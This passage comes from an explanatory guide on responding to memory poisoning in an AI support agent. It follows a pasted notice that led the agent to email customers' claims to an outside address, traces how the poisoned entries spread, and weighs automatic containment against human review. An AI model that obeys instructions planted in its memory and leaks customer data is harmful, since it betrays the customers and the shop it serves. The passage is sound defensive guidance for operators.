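| Each unknown address belongs to a customer whose session ran at the same time | The software is mixing up sessions |
| An employee supplied the entry, and the address is one letter away from the courier's | A typing error |
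| The courier owns the address and asked for copies of one customer's claim | The model turned a single request into a general rule |
| The emails continue in replays without the entry | The cause is something other than this entry |

The investigator traces the entry forward. The 14 sessions that retrieved it wrote seven new entries, and a later session used one of those to write an eighth. She quarantines all nine. Three of them contain the address, so if she had deleted only the original, the agent could still have followed the other copies. Restoring Sunday's memory store would have removed all nine, but also about 2,000 other entries. The shop also has to contact the 12 customers whose details went to a stranger, and check whether it must report the breach. *SoK* recommends turning each incident into a regression test, so the shop would save the pasted notice and try it on every new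 version of the agent.

### Automatic containment or human review?

AWS's *Agentic security* recommends containing some behaviour immediately and leaving the rest to human judgement. The number of false alerts limits how much an operator can automate. The best detector on RAS-Eval would raise an estimated 142 false alerts a day. If each one shut the support agent down for ten minutes, the agent would be offline for 1,420 of the day's 1,440 minutes. An outsider who learned what sets off an alert could also shut the agent down on purpose.

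Waiting for a person to review an alert is also risky, because the agent can keep acting. If nobody reads alerts for eight hours overnight, the agent could issue about 67 refunds. The reviewer may also dismiss a real warning, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack.

Graded responses reduce both costs, since a false alert does less harm when the response is small. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends restricting permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly, limiting its use of resources, and keeping part of the service running when something fails. It also recommends human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, with the system's designers or operators deciding which actions those are, not the agent. For the support agent, the responses might be:

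| Response | What changes | Suitable alert |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | At most three customer lookups per session | A burst of calls with an unclear cause |
| Approval | An employee approves refunds and emails in the flagged session | An unusual amount or recipient |
| Read-only access | The agent can search help articles and look up orders, but can't pay, send emails or write to memory | Several sessions affected by one suspicious entry |
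| Full containment | AWS's three steps | Strong evidence of stolen credentials or a changed configuration |

If the shop suspects data theft, read-only access has to exclude lookup_customer, because the agent could still reveal a record in its reply to the customer. A rate limit slows the theft of many records but doesn't stop a thief who needs only one.

Requiring an employee's approval works best when false alerts are frequent. If a tenth of the 144 sessions flagged each day include a refund, an employee would review about 14 refunds a day, which takes a little over an hour at five minutes each. The number would be higher if the detector flags refund sessions more often than others. Many detectors examine a session only after it ends, so the shop would have to hold every refund and email for a few minutes until the detector finished, but most customers would hardly notice the delay.

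How easily staff can lift a restriction also matters. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security, lets users remove some restrictions by passing a challenge but keeps others in place until the security team has investigated. The shop could let a customer release a held email by logging in again and confirming the recipient. That would clear many false alerts without involving an employee, but it wouldn't help if the customer were the attacker.

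AWS recommends that more than one person approve the agent's return after full containment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* proposes restoring network and messaging access gradually, and only after issuing new credentials, checking the access rules and running a small-scale trial. The shop could first let the agent answer questions, then allow memory writes and emails, and restore refunds last. AWS also advises rehearsing containment every quarter, which would show the shop how long its snapshot takes and whether any password still works after containment.
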